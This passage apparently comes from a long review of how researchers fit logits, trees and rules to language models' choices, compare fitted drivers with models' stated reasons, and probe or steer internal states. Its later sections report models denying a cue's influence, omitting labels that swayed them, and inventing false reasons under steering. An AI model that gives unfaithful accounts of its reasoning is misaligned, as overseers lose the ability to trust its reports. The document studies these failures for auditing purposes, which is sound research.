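*Y_s* is the judgment, each *X_j* is a cue, β is the weight the judge gives that cue, and ε is the part of the judgment that the cues don't explain. Comparing the two sets of weights might show, for example, that a doctor relies heavily on a test that is only weakly related to the disease.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used the method to compare language models with institutions. They took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues. They fitted one logit to the court's decisions and another to each of ten language models' decisions on the same cases. They compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions.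 The similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also tended to reach the same decisions as the court.

Weller and Barkett call this similarity "process alignment" and write that the weights capture the "actual cue-weighting function the model implements". The second claim goes too far, because their data contain only the cues and the decisions, and many processes could produce the same decisions from the same cues. Their discussion of the method's limits is more careful, describing high similarity as a proxy for equivalent processes and not direct evidence of them.

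A low weight is also ambiguous, because the model may have missed the cue or recognised it and disregarded it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested separately whether language models could identify a cue and whether changing it altered their judgments, and found that a model could identify a cue that did not affect its judgments. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, therefore splits the judge's side of the lens into how a language model represents the cues internally and how it turns that representation into an answer. Researchers can only infer these steps in a person, but they can examine a language model's internal states directly.

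### Different rules, identical choices

Two different processes can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose two language models must each choose which of two groups to save, and the groups differ only in number and age. One model follows the rule "save more people; if the numbers are equal, save the younger group". The other gives a group 2 points for each extra person and 1 point for being younger, then saves the group with more points.

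Let *n* be the number of people in group A minus the number in group B. Let *y* be 1 if A is younger, −1 if B is younger, and 0 if the ages match. A's lead in points is:

$$S=2n+y$$

If A has at least one more person, *S* is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the score favours A whatever the ages. If B has at least one more, *S* is at most −1, so the score favours B. If the groups are the same size, *S* equals *y*, and the score favours the younger group. The two language models make the same choice in every possible scenario of this kind, and both tie when the groups match in number and age. Testing them on more of these scenarios would therefore not distinguish them.

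A third language model might make the same choices by comparing ages first. It starts with the younger group and switches to the older group only if the older group is larger. If the ages match, it saves the larger group.

Distinguishing the rule from the score requires another attribute. Suppose that both groups are pedestrians and that each may be crossing on green or on red. The extended rule is "save more people; if equal, save those crossing legally; if still equal, save the younger". The extended score gives 2 points per extra person, 1.5 for crossing legally and 1 for youth. If three older people are crossing on red and two younger people on green, the rule selects the three, but the score selects the two because their 2.5 points for youth and legality outweigh the 2 points for the extra person.

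The rule and the score give different answers only when the larger group has exactly one extra person and the smaller group is both younger and crossing legally. If each group has one to five members and a researcher draws every attribute at random, this happens in 2% of scenarios. It never happens with group sizes of two, four and six, as in the GPT-4 study, because the smallest difference is then two people, worth 4 points, which youth and legality together cannot outweigh. Even a full factorial design would not reveal this difference between the rule and the score unless the researcher chose group sizes that differ by one.

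If the language model saves the three older people, this rules out the particular score but not every weighted score, because one that gave 3 points per extra person instead of 2 would still match the rule. Occasional exceptions to the rule can provide further evidence. When the groups differ only in number, a logit with a weight of 2 per person predicts that the language model will save the larger group 88% of the time with one extra person and 98% with two. A language model that followed the rule but departed from it at random in 12% of cases would save the larger group 88% of the time in both.

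### What decides the order of a tree's splits

Xu and colleagues suggested that a tree's hierarchy reflects the order of a language model's reasoning, and they write in their abstract that the tree method uncovered "conditions considered by the models". The idea about order can be tested on a chooser that follows the simple rule about number and age, because that chooser's procedure is known.

Suppose a language model always checks number first and uses age only to break ties, and one group is always younger than the other. In one experiment, group A is larger in a third of the scenarios, group B is larger in a third, and the groups are equal in size in the rest. Splitting on whether A is larger lowers the Gini impurity by 0.25, while splitting on age lowers it by only 0.06, so the tree splits on number first.

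In another experiment, the groups are equal in size in 80% of the scenarios. Splitting on whether A is larger now lowers the impurity by 0.06 and splitting on age lowers it by 0.32, so the tree splits on age first. The language model has followed the same steps throughout, and only the mix of scenarios has changed.

The order of the splits therefore does not show the order in which a model reasons. In the first experiment, a language model that considered age first would make exactly the same choices, and so produce the same tree with number at the top. The order of the splits in GPT-4's tree likewise depended on the mix of scenarios in the design.

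### Why many models fit equally well

The equivalence in the example was exact, but approximate agreement is much more common. Suppose two attributes vary independently on the same scale, and one score gives them weights of 2 and 1 while another weights them equally. The correlation between the scores is:

$$r=\frac{2\times1+1\times1}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}}=0.95$$

Suppose a language model chooses between options using a score that gives one attribute twice the weight of another. If the differences between the options follow a normal distribution, an equal-weight score would predict about 90% of the model's choices. A researcher who reported only this accuracy might wrongly conclude that the attributes mattered equally. With enough answers, the researcher could find that weights of 2 and 1 fit better, but could not tell this from the high accuracy alone.

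Similar results surprised psychologists who were predicting real outcomes from test scores and grades. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a report from the Oregon Research Institute, reviewed cases in which linear models predicted better than human judges even though the models' weights had the correct signs but were otherwise random.

Models with different forms can be even harder to separate than models with different weights. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) examined how systems that process images and text respond when the two conflict. It compared a formula that adds the two kinds of evidence with one that also lets them interact. In three of the systems, the shares of variation explained by the two formulas differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Freedman and Toni found a similar near-tie between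 fitted forms.

Leo Breiman, who co-developed CART, later called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It arises partly because most experiments contain few scenarios on which the competing models disagree. Random variation in the answers makes it worse, since a few exceptions to a rule may be real or due to chance.

### How people choose who gets a kidney

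Interviews can reveal steps in a decision that choices alone do not. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patients differed in the years of life they could expect to gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

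In one comparison, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A, but some of them described quite different reasoning. One ignored working hours and waiting time and judged that every other relevant factor favoured A. Another counted three advantages for A and two for B, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. A third dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and chose A because A could expect to live five years longer. A fitted model would record the same answer from all three.

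Half of the participants treated an attribute non-linearly, with a threshold or in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about what mattered, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that standard preference models are inadequate. A linear model does not capture thresholds or changing weights. Rules can express both, but covering every situation might take far too many rules, and they would have to differ from person to person.

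This is good evidence that simple models leave out much of what people say they do. The study did not fit any such models to the participants' answers, so it does not show how well the models would predict their choices. Psychologist D also described a complicated procedure, but a weighted sum predicted his ratings slightly better than a formula based on his description. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five decision strategies, many said that assigning weights to attributes was closest to their own, although they could not give precise weights.

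### Predicting a verdict from separate ratings

A much larger study measured how well a weighted sum can predict language models' choices. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to choose the better of two responses to a request, for 50,013 pairs. They also asked each model to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million queries. They then fitted a logit for each model to predict its overall verdicts from its attribute comparisons.

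For four of the models, the study reports how often the fixed ratings predicted the overall verdict:

| Language model | Verdicts predicted correctly | After adding a six-point rubric to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.4% | 76.2% |

A simple sum predicts the verdicts much better than a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time, but even with 87 attributes it gets 15% to 23% of the original verdicts wrong. Some of these errors may come from inconsistent answers, and others from attributes missing from the list or from combinations that a sum cannot express. Giving the language model a rubric of six criteria to apply made its verdicts harder to predict from the original ratings in all four cases.

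A model's ratings may partly follow from the preference they are supposed to explain, because a model that prefers one response overall may rate it higher on clarity, correctness and much else. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the main reason for the good fit. When they used the same set of ratings for every model, the logits still predicted about 82% of verdicts, almost exactly the same share as with each model's own ratings.

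The weights were also stable, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99 when estimated from different halves of a model's data. By comparison, the average correlation between different models' weights was about 0.6. Cao and colleagues nevertheless write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". They add that a model may weight an attribute differently depending on the request.

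Their rubric experiment gives a further reason for caution. They also fitted weights to reference labels, which recorded the response that a person, another AI system or a benchmark preferred. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with these labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the weights fitted to its choices moved slightly further from those fitted to the labels.

### Using a summary for an audit

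The best reply to this view is to accept most of it and argue that a summary can still be useful. An auditor can learn a lot about whether a language model treats foreign loan applicants differently without knowing how it reaches its decisions. For that purpose, a summary is enough if it predicts the language model's decisions on future applicants.

Weller and Barkett ran such an audit by giving five language models 1,000 loan applications from a German dataset whose historical decisions gave weight to the applicant's sex and status as a foreign worker. They then told the models how heavily those past decisions had weighted each cue. The average share of the models' fitted weights on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the average share on loan length rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on foreign-worker status fell in four models and did not change in the fifth.

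Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to using protected attributes. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because one share tends to shrink when others grow. Still, the audit shows that the models adopted the financial part of the policy without relying more on nationality. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this, because it stayed close to chance.

A model that only summarises a judge's decisions can be more useful than the judge. Dawes reports that when 29 clinical psychologists predicted from test profiles whether patients had a neurosis or a psychosis, linear models of their judgments were more accurate than 26 of the psychologists. The usual explanation is that the model applies a judge's general policy consistently and leaves out day-to-day variation. This can be a drawback in an audit, because the decisions that depart from that policy may be the ones that do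 the most harm.

The summary's usefulness depends on whether it holds for new kinds of cases. To test this, an auditor should hold back a whole type of scenario, such as those in which a smaller group is both younger and crossing legally, and check whether a logit fitted to the others predicts the language model's choices there. Holding back a random tenth of the scenarios is not enough, because the scenarios used for fitting will include very similar ones.

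It also helps to fit several kinds of model and look for cases on which they disagree. If a logit, a tree and a simple rule make the same prediction for every applicant a bank is likely to see, the auditor does not need to know which is closest to the mechanism. Where they disagree, the auditor should test the language model on those applicants next. The rule and the score give opposite answers in the dilemma with the three older pedestrians and the two younger ones, and a random design would need about 50 scenarios to include a similar one.

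## Whether the fitted reason matches the reason the model gives

An auditor can also ask a language model why it chose one patient or product over another. The answer gives a first test of the three views. If fitted weights show priorities that a language model can report, the attribute it names should usually be the one that drives the choice in the fitted model. When the two attributes differ, the auditor can remove each in turn from the question and see which removal changes the choice.

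### A choice and a one-word reason

Freedman and Toni ran this comparison on their drug, policy and software problems. A drug's four attributes, for example, were efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. They gave the model a goal, such as the best patient outcome over five years, and asked for one option and the most important attribute for choosing it, in a form such as "A. Safety."

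Each subject area had 400 problems for fitting the logit and 100 for testing it. Every problem came in four versions, which covered two attribute orders and, for each order, both ways of assigning the two products to options A and B. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B were each run with and without extended reasoning, for eight settings in total.

The logit's inputs were the differences between the two options. With low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1, a difference *d* can run from −2 to 2. The contribution of attribute *f* is its weight times its difference:

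$$C_f=\beta_f\,d_f$$

The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the logit predicts. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.4 for durability, with no constant. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and safety, one level worse on adherence, and equal on durability. The contributions are 1.0, 0.8, −0.5 and 0, which sum to 1.3 in favor of A, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.79. Efficacy is the fitted driver, but safety contributes almost as much.

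### How often the two agree

The logit was 80.4% accurate on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. But the attribute the language model named matched the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from how the driver is defined. When the logit predicts the wrong option, its driver is an advantage of the option the language model rejected. If the language model gives an advantage of the option it chose as its reason, the two cannot match, so even perfect self-knowledge would produce a score of only about 80%. The score of 61.0% is about three-quarters of that maximum.

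On the other hand, many matches are easy to get. If the levels were equally likely, each option had exactly one advantage in about a quarter of the problems, and a model that named that advantage was bound to match whenever the logit had predicted the choice. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would have scored about 56%, not much below the actual average of 61.0%.

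The match rate also varied widely around the average. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the fitted driver in 85.2% of its policy choices, close to the 89.0% ceiling for that setting. GPT-5-nano without reasoning named it in only 36.8% of its choices in the software problems, although the logit predicted 86.5% of those choices. A language model's choices can therefore be very predictable even when the reasons it gives are a poor guide to what those choices depend on.

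Disagreement was most common when two attributes mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni used the driver of the option the model had chosen and sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions. The stated reason differed from the driver in 42.0% of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Naming safety instead of efficacy in the drug example would be a minor mismatch. The low figure for large gaps is probably due in part to the easy problems, because an option with only one advantage usually has a large gap.

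The form of the fitted model made almost no difference to how often the fitted reason matched the stated one. The match rate was 60.9% with a version in which a two-level difference could count for more or less than twice a one-level difference, and 60.5% with the flexible model that had predicted choices barely better than the logit. These three forms gave the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases. But all three used the same four attributes, so their similar results do not show that those attributes were the right ones.

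The stated reasons were at least sensible. Two control versions of the drug problems replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named that attribute in no more than 0.3% of their answers.

Freedman and Toni also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. The top-scoring attribute was more consistent across versions and repeats than the one-word reason, but it matched the fitted driver no more often (61.3%). In three of the eight settings, the models gave a positive score to nearly nine in ten of the attributes on which the two options were equal. Such an attribute cannot decide between the options, so these models were partly rating how much it matters in general. Models may do the same when they give a one-word reason.

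### Removing each attribute in turn

Freedman and Toni ran the removal test with GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all without reasoning. They either deleted an attribute or set it to the medium level for all options. In 314 cases, the attribute the model gave as its reason differed from the one that drove its choice.

| Change to the question | Choice changed after removing the fitted driver | Choice changed after removing the stated attribute |
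|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Equalise the attribute | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Where the fitted driver and the model's stated reason disagreed, the fitted driver better predicted which change to a question would matter more to the choice. This is some evidence that the logit is more than a record of old answers. But equalised questions look much like the questions used for fitting, so a good summary of behaviour should predict the answers to them too. The result does not show that the fitted weights are the model's priorities.

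Some of the changed choices were probably noise, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time across versions and repeats. The 36.0% therefore does not show that the stated attribute mattered in a third of cases, and the difference between the two columns is more informative than either rate alone.

A removal test can also miss an attribute that mattered. In the drug example, A's lead falls from 1.3 to 0.3 without efficacy and to 0.5 without safety, so A is still the more likely choice in each case. When both are removed, B leads by 0.5. The two attributes together therefore decided the choice, but removing them one at a time would suggest that neither made a difference.

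Another drawback of deleting an attribute is that the model may guess the missing level. Equalising the attribute avoids this. The two methods gave nearly the same result for the fitted driver, so guessing is unlikely to explain that result.

Stated reasons were also less stable than choices. In a separate set of problems, the models chose between hospital cybersecurity plans described by six attributes. Making the plans equal on one attribute changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9% to 24% of cases, depending on the attribute, and changed its stated reason in 17% to 43%.

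None of these problems was a moral dilemma. The models had a goal to optimise, and efficacy and reliability were uncontroversial reasons to give. A language model that favours women in a driverless-car dilemma may be much less likely to name gender as its reason, and it may cite a principle, such as fairness, that is not among the attributes. A moral version of the test would have to allow for such answers, perhaps by asking the model both to pick an attribute from a list and to give a reason in its own words.

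### When the true weights are known

Freedman and Toni checked the models' stated reasons against a fitted logit, which could itself be wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training language models to make choices using weights that the researchers had set.

One experiment used 100 invented shopping tasks, each for a different character. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. The options in each task varied on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were then fine-tuned on 50 choices per character that followed these weights. The training examples included the options and choices but not the weights.

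To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues fitted logits to 50 new choices for each character. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50.

These correlations are moderate, but they are hard to explain as guesswork. Random weights are as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess them from common sense. Before the extra training, the two models gave reports that correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were in other conversations.

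This is a stronger test of accuracy than a comparison with a logit alone because the intended weights are known. The logit's weights would not have matched them so closely if it had badly misrepresented how the models chose. In ordinary choices, a report and a logit may agree only because both match common sense.

The reports improved after a second round of training, in which the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose weights no one had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this gain may come from learning how to use the scale, such as giving a negative number to an attribute that counts against an option.

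A model may report its reasons accurately without observing its decision. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to use certain weights might also train it to report them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that a model may base its reports on stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring the decision as it happens. This would matter most when a decision departs from the model's general policy, because stored knowledge of the policy would then give the wrong reason.

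A model can also learn to choose by certain weights without learning to report them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the training on five sizes of the open model Qwen3. All five learned to choose by the intended weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report them accurately. In a tuned version of that model, which the researchers had never trained to report anything, the correlation between intended weights and choices rose from 0.82 to 0.92 late in training, while the correlation between choices and reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

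### Influences that explanations leave out

In those experiments, the researchers asked about attributes that were supposed to matter. Language models seem to do worse with influences that should not.

After some of their life-saving and BBQ questions, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had not affected its choice.

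Some of these denials are true. Suppose a model saves the old in 50 of 100 answers without a cue, and in 35 of 100 after a cue in favour of the old. If the cue only ever shifted answers away from saving the old, it changed 15 of them, and a model that always denied its influence would be right about the other 85. But an auditor who relied on the denials would never find the overall pattern.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which denied the cue's effect in 75% of its backfires on BBQ and 83% of its backfires in the life-saving choices. DeepSeek had few backfires in the life-saving choices and acknowledged the cue's effect in 92% of them.

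Other explanations leave out the influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two short stories or two answers to a question, and to explain why. They labelled the texts as dating from 1950 or 2025, or as written by a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown author. GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when it was labelled as the newer one, and 42% when it was labelled as the older one. Many of the other shifts were only a few percentage points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

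None of the justifications mentioned a label. The models cited clarity, completeness and similar qualities. But they had been asked why the chosen text was better, and a date is not a good answer to that. They may have been listing the text's merits rather than the causes of their choice. Moral explanations can have the same problem, since a model asked why it is right to save a group, rather than what made it choose that group, may give a justification instead of a cause.

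### Reasons given before and after the decision

The timing of an explanation also matters. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of language models 640 driverless-car dilemmas that varied the gender, age, social status, fitness and number of the people at risk. The models either reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterwards.

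Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist and appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution. The other eight were deontological and appealed to rules or duties, such as obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. The share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones was 0.052 when the reasons came before the decision and 0.230 when they came after it. These differences correspond to an almost even split and a split of about 62% to 38% in favour of consequentialist reasons.

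The choices also changed, apparently in the opposite direction. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger group 79.2% of the time if they reasoned first and 64.1% of the time if they decided first. Models that decided first therefore referred more to outcomes in their explanations but saved fewer people. This is possible partly because "consequentialist" reasoning covers more than counting lives. For example, a model could save one doctor over five criminals and cite the doctor's future contribution.

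When models gave their reasons before choosing rather than after, the share of each type of reason also generally correlated more strongly, across models, with how often they saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that reasoning before the decision gives a more faithful picture than an explanation added later, but they acknowledge that correlations between models cannot establish this. A model that writes its reasons first might still give the same answer it would have given without them.

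In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the models gave their choice before their reason. Extended reasoning, when used, came before both. With it, the stated attribute matched the fitted driver more often for three of the four model families (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B), by 5 to 20 percentage points in all three subject areas. For Ministral-3-14B it matched less often, but the logit also predicted that model's choices much less accurately with reasoning, at about 65%.

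The order changes the choices themselves, so a researcher should fit the logit to answers collected in the same way as the reasons. Otherwise, the researcher would be comparing the model's reasons for one set of choices with the factors that drove a different set.

### How well people know their own weights

People's knowledge of their own weights is imperfect too, so a 61% match is not a failing peculiar to machines. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises decades of research in which the weights people reported only partly matched the weights fitted to their judgments. An influential 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people explain their judgments with plausible theories about what ought to have mattered. Such explanations are right only when the theory is, so they miss influences that are not obvious. The language models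 that ignored the date labels fit this description well.

Newer evidence is more favorable to people's self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes per option, and then to report the weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Given a description of the study of homes, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of only 0.44 on average.

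The task was easy for about half of the people choosing homes, who used a single attribute and only had to say which one. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also knew more about their own weights than paid observers could infer from seeing all of their choices. The observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the 0.74 and 0.75 that their models reached after training in self-report with the best human figures, around 0.80. The comparison is rough because the people reported their own preferences after being told to pay attention to how they chose, while the models reported the random tastes of fictional characters.

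Earlier research on people had assumed that everyone chose by a weighted sum of all the attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that this described only 40% of their participants. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. A person who accurately reported a shortcut would have looked mistaken when compared with a logit that assumed a weighted sum, so some of the earlier evidence of poor self-knowledge may have come from faults in the fitted models.

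### Why a stated reason and a fitted driver disagree

A mismatch between the fitted and stated reasons is a failure of self-knowledge only when it arises because the chooser lacks insight. Chen and colleagues distinguish this explanation from two others: the choices are inconsistent, or the researcher measured the wrong attributes.

The smaller Qwen3 models are a clear case of poor self-knowledge, because they used the trained weights consistently but could not report them. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open-weight models did no better than guessing at reporting whether researchers had interfered with their internal processing. A model trained specifically for the task was almost always right, so this failure is not inevitable.

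**Noisy choices.** If a language model's answers vary by chance, the fitted weights are uncertain, and so is the identity of the fitted driver. Suppose two contributions are really 1.0 and 0.9, and the estimate of each has an independent standard error of 0.1. The logit will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and a model that correctly named the larger one would then seem to be mistaken. Noise also lowers the correlation between reported and fitted weights:

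$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_w R_s}$$

*R_w* and *R_s* are the reliabilities of the fitted and reported weights. Each is the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same weights. If *R_w* is 0.8 and *R_s* is 0.7, the fitted and reported weights of a model with perfect self-knowledge would have a correlation of only 0.75. A researcher can estimate *R_w* by fitting the logit separately to two halves of the choices, and *R_s* by asking the model for its report more than once.

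A fitted reason can differ from the stated one because the analysis measured the wrong attributes. Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a dataset in which 1,396 people said which qualities they valued in a chatbot's responses and then rated real ones. One version of the analysis used simple text measures, such as counting numbers and capitalised words to estimate how factual and informative a response was. On these measures, people's stated priorities had almost no relation to their ratings. But people who valued a quality did give higher ratings to responses from the chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. Someone who had only the text measures might have concluded that people did not know which qualities they wanted.

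A logit could easily make an accurate stated reason look wrong if the experimenter didn't record the relevant feature. For example, a language model that protects whoever is most vulnerable might give "vulnerability" as its reason when the experimenter has recorded only age and whether each group is inside the car. The logit would attribute the choices to one of those two features. To test whether vulnerability explains the choices, the researcher could add a new source of it, such as a pedestrian on crutches, and see whether the language model protects that person as well.

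## What measurements inside the model can add

A researcher can test whether a language model protects vulnerable people by adding a pedestrian on crutches to a dilemma and observing the model's choice. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also look for vulnerability, age or the traffic signal in the numbers that the network computes between the question and the answer. If an attribute in the fitted logit or tree has a counterpart in those numbers, and changing that counterpart changes the choice, then the logit or tree captures something about how the model reaches its choices, as well as summarising them.

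A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of often several thousand numbers for every token. This list is the token's internal state. The model computes its answer from the state at the last token of the prompt, so many studies examine that state.

### Reading an attribute and changing it

Researchers can read an attribute by recording a model's internal states for many questions and fitting a formula, called a probe, that predicts the attribute from those states. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models moral questions in two styles, one about whether an action was acceptable given a stated rule and the other about whether it was acceptable considering its effects on the people involved. The probe was also a binary logit, but it used the numbers in one internal state to predict the style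 of the question.

The probe classified every test question correctly when the questions followed the templates used in training. On 32 questions that Shi phrased in new ways, it got 19 right, compared with 24 for a simple keyword search. Much of what the probe learned was probably the wording of the templates.

To change the internal activity, the researcher can add a vector to the state while the model is running, a method called steering:

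$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here *h* is the internal state, *v* is the direction found with the probe, and α is the steering strength. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B along the style direction and measured the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable". For rule-based questions about permissible actions, the log-odds rose by 2.0 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. The questions stayed the same, so the change in the state must have caused the change in the answers.

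It is less clear what the direction represents. The same push raised the log-odds of "acceptable" for every kind of question, including those about wrong actions. Shi attributes this to a learned association between rules and permission. Two random directions of equal size had less than half the effect, so the result did not come only from disturbing the model's state. But removing the style direction from the state had almost no selective effect, so the model's answers do not seem to depend on it.

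A probe can show that a model's internal state contains some information, but the model may never use that information. After a model has read "three elderly men", a probe can almost certainly recover their age from its internal states, even if the model always answers "Case 1". Steering gives evidence about whether a state affects the answer, because it changes the state while keeping the question the same.

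The direction that best predicts a feature from the model's internal activity can also be a poor one for changing the model's choice. Suppose youth raises two internal numbers by 1 each. For unrelated reasons, the first also varies with a variance of 1, and the second with a variance of only 0.01. If these variations are independent, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, so it gives the second number 100 times the weight of the first. If the model's choice depends only on the first number, shifting the internal activity along the probe's direction will hardly affect the choice.

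Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of separation for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for reading a concept differed from the best for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. In their main comparison, they set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. This prevented a direction from scoring better just because it disturbed the model more.

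*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which steered Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, had a similar result. The direction that best separated the cases raised the rate of the intended behaviour from 13% to only 16%, while another direction raised it to 53%. Steering can also damage a model's output. In one setting, 98% of the answers were repetition loops, but the setting still scored 28% on an automatic check.

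### A small network trained on Moral Machine choices

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, built a network small enough to examine in detail. It is a transformer, like most language models, but has only two layers and 104,000 parameters. Its input is the number of characters of each of 23 types, such as girl, doctor or criminal, in each outcome, rather than text. After training on the choices of Moral Machine visitors, it predicted 77% of the choices in new scenarios.

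In its "causal intervention", the team varied which characters appeared in 20,000 artificial scenarios. After adjusting for group size, a pregnant woman raised the network's preference for an outcome by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9, while a criminal lowered it by 10 and an old woman by 6. Like average marginal component effects (AMCEs), these figures come from changing the input, so they don't measure anything inside the network.

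The team then examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Attention in the first layer was most closely related to the network's bias against criminals, and attention in the second to its preference for humans over animals. Goel and colleagues conclude that the first layer detects individual traits and the second compares the outcomes. This conclusion rests on correlations, because they did not alter the attention to see whether the biases changed.

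Only one test changed the network itself, by switching off some of its neurons. Goel and colleagues derived a weight for each type of character from the network's choices between pairs of characters, then scored real scenarios by adding up the weights, much as a logit would. The sign of the score matched the network's choice 92.1% of the time. They found 45 neurons, out of 256 in one part of the second layer, whose activity was enough to recover that sign in about 95% of cases. Switching off these neurons lowered the match between score and choice to 90.8%, while switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

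Part of this network therefore corresponds to a weighted sum and has a small influence on the choice. Always guessing the more common outcome would match the score 77.7% of the time, and the 45 neurons account for only about 8% of the network's margin over that guess. The rest of that margin must depend on other parts of the network, or on parts that can take over when these neurons are off.

A general language model may work quite differently from the network that Goel and colleagues used. They assumed that moral choice depends on who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on, and they gave the network these facts as separate inputs. A language model has to infer from a sentence that the "two elderly men" are old, male and inside the car. It has also learned to do many other things, so it may use the same mechanism for a moral dilemma as for questions of taste or fact.

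### Shared directions and ethical theories

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report evidence of such a shared mechanism in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as one on legal abortion, and found the direction along which its internal states varied most. In a middle layer, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a state's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

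Steering along the direction changed the model's ratings of the statements. It also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, but not its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". Nearly the same direction separated true from false claims about the order of the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it often made up a reason for it. For example, it justified putting "ice" before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

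The closest counterpart to this scale in a logit is the utility difference, not an attribute weight. Two language models could put a dilemma at the same point on the scale, one because of age and the other because of the number of people. The invented reasons also make it harder to use stated reasons as evidence. Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer may follow from a leaning it already has.

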